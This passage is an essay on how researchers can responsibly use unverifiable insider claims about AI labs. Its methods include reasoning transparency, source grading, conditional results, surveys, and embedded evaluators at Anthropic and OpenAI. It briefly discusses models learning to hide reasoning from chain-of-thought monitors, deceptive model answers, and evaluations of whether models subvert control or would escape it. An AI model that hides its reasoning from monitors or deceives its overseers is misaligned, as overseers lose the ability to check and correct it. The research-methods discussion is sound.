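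A private claim also helped create a false impression of OpenAI. Before the company disclosed its accident, Redwood Research praised it for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure. Redwood based this praise partly on how frankly OpenAI's models described their own misbehaviour, and partly on having heard that people at the company were working hard to prevent the problem. They may well have been, but an insider can truthfully report that colleagues are trying to follow a practice without knowing whether they have succeeded.

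Even if graders never saw the reasoning, the premise would not be fully true. Training on a model's final answers can also affect how it reasons. Labs also train new models on text from old ones, and Anthropic said that some distant ancestors of Mythos Preview had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that such indirect effects do more than the accidents to make Claude models less open about their reasoning.

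The argument from working memory has weakened as well. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI found its GPT-6 Astra substantially less monitorable than earlier models and able to do many more tasks with no chain of thought. According to press reports, the model uses a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Safety researchers don't need to rely on that rumour, because OpenAI's own measurements already show that the old assumption is less secure, whatever the cause.

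### A rumour that held up

Some unsourced beliefs about labs have helped researchers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size and architecture. That June, the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a well-known engineer at Meta, replied that he might have heard the same.

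In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore store a lot while using only a fraction of its parameters on each token. In July, SemiAnalysis published a more detailed account, reporting 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two active at a time, and about 1.8 trillion parameters in total.

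The two accounts differ on the number of experts but give almost the same total, since 8 × 220 is 1,760 and 16 × 111 is 1,776. Both sources may have known the true size. They may also have had a common source, with somebody along the way turning two active experts of 111 billion into one of 220 billion.

Later evidence mostly fits these claims. In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, and his company's slides used an example called "GPT-MoE-1.8T". Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and may have known the figure directly, but its staff could also have read it in SemiAnalysis. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open models that anyone could inspect. Both were mixtures of experts, which shows that OpenAI uses the method but not that it did so in GPT-4. It is now very likely that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts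 and plausible that it had about 1.8 trillion parameters, but at least one of the two expert counts must be wrong.

A researcher who acted on the rumour in 2023 would have chosen well. Google had already published large mixture-of-experts models, so she could have studied the method from public papers and needed the rumour only as a hint that it was worth using at the largest scale. Mistral released a strong open model of this kind that December, and DeepSeek built R1 on another, though either company might have done so without the rumour. But the beliefs about GPT-4 and o1 looked much alike when they were new. Both came from well-connected people, made technical sense and lacked confirmation from OpenAI.

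### Why remembered cases give no error rate

Counting such stories doesn't show how often rumours about labs are wrong, because people remember some claims much better than others. Suppose 1,000 claims circulate and 300 of them, or 30 per cent, are false. If people remember 5 per cent of the false claims, because embarrassing mistakes make good stories, and 1 per cent of the true ones, they will recall 15 false claims and 7 true ones, and conclude that about two-thirds of rumours are false. If they remember successful leaks better, and so recall 5 per cent of the true claims and 1 per cent of the false ones, they will recall 35 true claims and 3 false ones, and put the error rate at about 8 per cent.

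Many claims are also never confirmed or refuted. A list of settled claims, like Ruth's record of her friend's accuracy, would cover launches much better than abandoned experiments.

Even settled claims can be hard to score. "o1 uses search" is probably false of how o1 answers questions and unsettled for its training. But Lambert points out that reinforcement learning can be counted as a kind of search, which would make the claim true. Someone who wants to show that rumours are reliable could therefore mark it correct, and a sceptic could mark it wrong. To estimate an error rate fairly, somebody would have to write down the exact claims before anyone knew the answers, include the dull ones, and report how many were never settled.

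## How to make a private claim usable in published work

Nobody has measured how often private claims turn out to be true, so Ruth can't defend one by citing a success rate. She has to help readers judge the particular claim, or write her paper so that they don't need to believe it. Her latest draft says "labs have found that this method does not work", but her only evidence is what her friend saw of one lab's filter in one small model. She can fix the sentence in several ways, which vary in how much work they take and how much they risk exposing her friend.

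### Telling readers what kind of support a claim has

The easiest way to make a private claim more usable is for the author to say why she believes it. Muehlhauser (2017), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls this reasoning transparency. He thinks authors can help readers judge how much an analysis should change their minds by stating how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. He lists eighteen kinds of support, from careful study of research the author is qualified to assess to a half-remembered source that seemed trustworthy at the time.

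Ruth would have to label her claims differently. Her friend's remark is what Muehlhauser calls expert opinion "you can't easily assess". Her belief that no lab adds stories about honest machines is closer to a vague impression, because she held it before she asked anybody, and she should say so. In his report on consciousness, Muehlhauser tells readers that he already held its four main assumptions when he began, so that they don't credit his investigation for them.

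One of Muehlhauser's examples is a post whose author bases a view on "a large number of undocumented conversations". The author says the post can't realistically aim to be highly convincing, then separates the well-supported parts of the argument from those that depend on information the author couldn't fully share. A reader who distrusts the conversations can reject the parts that depend on them and keep the rest. In another example, Muehlhauser guesses what some clinical trials would cost and says the numbers come from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

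The charity evaluator GiveWell documents its sources much more thoroughly. Its review of the Against Malaria Foundation has 125 endnotes, and some notes in such reviews quote written summaries of interviews with experts. A published summary lets readers see the question as well as the answer, and the expert can correct it. Muehlhauser thinks this much documentation isn't worth the effort for most analysts. He also warns that many experts will speak frankly only if they stay anonymous, or will let an author cite them only on particular points. Ruth could offer her friend a half-page summary that doesn't name him and let him strike out whatever he likes, but every detail he leaves in narrows the list of people who could be the source.

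Ruth writes these labels herself, so readers cannot check that her source was as well placed as she suggests. Muehlhauser sometimes adds a prediction that would let them check part of a claim. When he called seven trials "only moderately pragmatic", he predicted in a footnote how they would score on a specific test. Ruth could write that she is 65 per cent confident that the lab's filter cut deceptive answers by less than 2 percentage points. That gives "didn't do much" a definite meaning, and anyone could score her prediction if the lab published the experiment, though that may take a long time because labs seldom publish failures.

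### Grading the speaker and the claim separately

Intelligence analysts also have to report claims from people they can't name. Under NATO's scale, they give each claim two grades, a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
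| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability unknown | 6: truth unknown |

Grading the source and the claim separately records differences that a single grade would hide. Ruth can write B4 for a trusted friend's claim that contradicts everything else she knows, and F1 for a stranger's claim that three other people have confirmed. F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge, but readers who don't know the scale may mistake them for the worst grades.

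Analysts don't seem to use the scale as its designers intended. In a 1968 study of American army reports, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that people mostly chose a letter and number of matching rank, such as B2, which suggests that they were recording one judgement twice. Samet found in 1975 that army officers attached quite different probabilities to the same grade. In *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019), Irwin and Mandel argued that such scales hide the analyst's subjective judgement more than they guide it, and proposed replacing the fixed grades with flexible guidelines that take account of context.

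I think Ruth should judge the source and the claim separately, as the grading system does, but leave out the letters. She can report her friend's record itself, such as that four of his five earlier remarks about his lab turned out to be right. Readers can then ask what the remarks were about and see how thin the record is, since somebody guessing at random would get at least four out of five right about 19 per cent of the time. For the claim itself, she can give a probability, which at least means the same thing to everybody. The grade of 1 is especially easy to misuse, because "confirmed by other sources" may only mean that several people repeated the same source.

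### Writing a result that holds either way

Ruth could also state the private claim as a condition instead of asserting it. A result of the form "if labs do X, then Y" stays true whether or not they do X. The 2025 position paper on chains of thought described what labs were doing in training, but there turned out to be exceptions. Had it said "if no grader reads the chain of thought, training is less likely to teach a model to hide things there", Anthropic's and OpenAI's later disclosures would not have contradicted it.

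An assumption is more useful when the author also reports what happens if it is false. Ruth doesn't know whether labs already add honest-machine stories to their training text. In her first experiment, which assumed that they don't, adding stories cut deceptive answers from 20 to 15 per cent. Suppose she now trains another pair of small models on text that already contains some honest-machine stories, and adding hers cuts deceptive answers only from 16 to 15 per cent. She can report that her method reduces deceptive answers by 5 percentage points for a lab that adds no such stories and by 1 point for a lab that does. A reader who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a given lab adds none would expect a reduction of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 points.

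Omar knows that his lab adds these stories, so he can find the answer for his employer without telling Ruth anything. None of the other repairs lets insiders use what they know without disclosing it.

This approach requires more experiments. Each uncertain premise doubles the number of cases, and five would produce 32, so Ruth should do this only for a premise her conclusion depends on. She also has to guess what "already adds stories" means in practice. If Omar's lab uses far more of them than she did, neither of her figures applies to it. Readers may also drop the "if" when they repeat her result, as customers dropped "slightly different" from OpenAI's description of text-davinci-002.

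### Testing the claim on models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer has released its parameters. Researchers can retrain it and examine its internals, so it is the closest thing outsiders have to a frontier lab's model. But Ruth couldn't use one to test the filter, because it has already been trained on the stories she wants to remove. She would have to pretrain her own.

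Claims about later stages of training are easier to test. Suppose another insider tells Ruth that honesty taught by fine-tuning disappears after reinforcement learning. She can fine-tune an open-weight model on honest answers, then measure its honesty before and after reinforcement learning. If the improvement disappears, she can publish the result under her own name.

Testing the open model would change her belief about the lab's closed model only modestly, because the two may differ in size, data and the amount of reinforcement learning. Suppose she gives the insider's claim a probability of 0.6. She thinks the open model would show the effect with probability 0.7 if the closed one does, and 0.4 if it doesn't. If the open model shows the effect, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, which raises her probability to 0.72. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, which lowers her probability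 to 0.43.

She can learn more by testing several sizes. If the models keep 60 per cent of the improvement at 1 billion parameters, 40 per cent at 8 billion and 20 per cent at 70 billion, it is more plausible that an even larger model would keep almost none. If they all keep 60 per cent, she should doubt that size explains what the insider saw. Testing models from several developers helps less than it appears to, since many developers train on similar web pages or distil from the same closed models.

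A result that matches the private claim shows that the effect can happen, while a mismatch shows that it doesn't happen everywhere. Ruth should therefore limit her conclusion to the models she tested. Reviewers can fairly object if her title names a closed model instead.

### Asking the lab for an answer on the record

Sometimes a lab will answer the question itself. OpenAI settled most of the argument about text-davinci-002 by publishing an index of its models, though the index was for researchers in general, not a reply to one of them.

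The wording of a question can determine whether the answer is misleading. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, surveyed companies using set answers with room for comments. OpenAI replied that outside evaluators may publish without its approval after it releases a model, but its comment limited this to tests that evaluators run by themselves on the released model. A yes-or-no question would have produced a misleading "yes", because results from testing before release were under a confidentiality agreement or needed approval.

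It also helps if someone outside the lab decides whether its answer is good enough. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* prints the company's disclosures next to the scorers' reasons. For example, OpenAI received a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can opt out.

Even a careful public answer can be firmer than what the company believes. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated from one indicator that progress had sped up by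 a factor of 1.97. The public wording was a fair report of the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. Ruth should ask for a number and its uncertainty, not only whether something has crossed a threshold.

A lab may also answer on the condition that its answer isn't published. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, it asked the company to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected to be essential. METR was unable to publish the responses with its review. The responses presumably improved METR's own judgement, but its readers still had to rely on METR.

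If Ruth asks only her friend's lab about one filter a week after a conference, someone may wonder who told her about it. She could instead send the same ten questions to five labs, but she should get her friend's agreement first. If nobody replies, she has learned almost nothing, because a lab that ignores most questions would probably ignore hers whether or not the claim was true.

### Asking many staff the same questions

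A planned study of staff, like the fifteen interviews Ruth considered earlier, can replace one person's remark with a count of how many employees report the same thing. She would publish totals and withhold any that describe only one or two people. But if she first reported that 6 of 15 employees had seen a filtering experiment, and then 5 of 14 after someone withdrew, anyone who knew who had left could work out that person's answer.

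Schuett and colleagues ran one such survey in 2023 for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. They asked 92 experts from leading labs, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do, and 51 replied. This is a reasonable way to learn about opinion, though people who disliked the subject may have ignored the invitation. It gives no direct evidence about what the labs were doing.

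Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR studied practice at Anthropic in 2026 by holding about fifteen interviews with employees over eleven weeks. METR's staff also examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, so they could compare what employees said with the company's records. Ruth could hold fifteen interviews, but she would have no internal data to compare them with.

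She also shouldn't settle a question of fact by majority. One person who ran the experiment is a better source than fourteen who never heard of it. She should ask everyone how they know, and report the answers of people who saw results separately from those of people who only heard about them. She should also find out whether everyone who saw results saw the same experiment, which she could do without naming it in print.

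Employees may refuse to answer, or lie, if they fear someone will trace the answer to them. Survey researchers address this with randomised response, a technique that goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician Stanley Warner. In one version, each person privately flips a coin. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone.

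Suppose Ruth asks 100 employees whether they have seen results from a filter like hers, and 60 say yes. The coin would have made about 50 of them say yes. The other 10 come from the roughly 50 people who answered honestly, so she estimates that 20 per cent have seen results. But the 95 per cent margin of error is about 19 percentage points, against 8 if she had asked 100 people directly and all had told the truth. She would need six times as many people to get the same precision, and few outsiders could recruit 600 lab employees. The coin also protects only the individual, so the total might still reveal one of the lab's secrets. An honest answer might still break an employee's confidentiality agreement.

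Staff sometimes provide their own count of how many of them hold an opinion, for example by signing a petition. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about slowing AI development. That is strong evidence that hundreds of them were willing to support the idea, but it doesn't show how many read the petition and declined to sign, which a survey could have measured.

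### Letting somebody trusted see the evidence

An editor who learned her friend's name could vouch for him but would still have only his word for the claim. Someone with access to the lab's files could check it much better, and a few outsiders have had such access since autumn 2026.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to examine the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It says they need expertise in testing frontier models and must be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants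 s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working on an agreed subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of their pilots, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

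| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six people | Six people for four months, studying whether models subvert attempts to align or control them | Six weeks studying OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a handful of models |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information, in METR's November report | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
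| Further limits on publishing | METR may disclose that redactions affected its findings | Nothing from talks with employees without OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Delay | METR published a week after its staff finished work | OpenAI may request one | OpenAI sees the report before release and may request a delay |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes in full Apollo's rule for publishing what employees tell it. Apollo may publish a claim only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule turns some private claims into on-record statements by the company, which Ruth cannot do with her friend's remark.

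Relying on the company to confirm claims also lets it choose which ones readers see. Suppose employees tell Apollo ten true things that flatter OpenAI and ten that don't, and Apollo can't confirm any of them by itself. If OpenAI attests to eight of the flattering claims and four of the others, readers will see twice as much good news as bad. If Apollo adds that OpenAI declined eight requests, readers can work out that between 4 and 12 of the 20 claims were unflattering. That range is wide, but it includes the correct number, 10, whereas readers who saw only the published statements would have guessed about 7.

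Access to employees is limited in other ways. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter an employee with a complaint about the company. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

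### What readers still have to take on trust

METR's November report on Anthropic, which relied on the company's employees and data, is the best test so far of what a reader gains. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment.

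METR begins its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by saying that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

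A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, because it could speed up other AI developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote. Since even the committee can't see the evidence, a reviewer of Ruth's paper won't be able to either.

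Redaction doesn't always leave such a large gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR could state in the report that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews an earlier Anthropic report, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. Ruth can easily do the same by marking the sentences in her paper that she would have written differently if she had never spoken to an insider.

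Some evidence suggests that evaluators with access don't simply repeat what the company tells them. After reading the private version of Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also said it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version alone could not have reached that second judgement with much confidence.

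Readers still have to trust that the company showed the evaluators what mattered. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but this wouldn't reveal files that Transluce never knew existed. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members, and evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. Some arrangements are also less independent than others. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

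Cotra (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks auditors have a useful role, but that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to use judgement, and other researchers can't improve the method if they can't see what that judgement rests on. I find this persuasive for broad conclusions about risk, but less so for a narrow factual claim like Ruth's. An evaluator who found the two training runs and their scores could confirm her claim in an afternoon, although nobody has yet given evaluators access for checking informal remarks.

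### Rewriting Ruth's sentence

Ruth can now return to the claim that "labs have found that this method does not work". Suppose her friend has approved everything she wants to write about him.

She could disclose her evidence by writing, "One employee of a frontier lab told us that he had seen results for a single small model, in which this filter made little difference to deception. We have not seen the results and do not know how good the filter was." This is longer than the original, but it replaces "labs" with one employee and "does not work" with a small effect in one small model. The employee may want her to cut "had seen results", because so few people had seen them that the phrase could identify him.

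A researcher who grades the source and the claim separately could write: "A frontier lab employee told us that this filter had little effect in one small model. Four of his five earlier remarks to us proved correct. We put the probability that he is right about the filter at about 0.65." If all five earlier remarks were about release dates, she has to say that too.

She can write the claim as a conditional result: "We did not test this filter. It works better than adding honest stories if it removes more than 5 percentage points of deceptive answers from a model like ours, and worse if it removes fewer." The 5 points come from her own experiment. This version doesn't mention her friend, so she could print it even if he had asked her not to mention a source.

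After a staff study, she might be able to write: "We interviewed 15 employees of four frontier labs. Six had seen results from a filter of this kind. Five of those six reported little effect, and one reported a clear reduction in deception." Only this version could justify the word "labs", and only if the five came from more than one lab. If all five saw the same two training runs, she should write that one lab found little effect and that five people remember it the same way.
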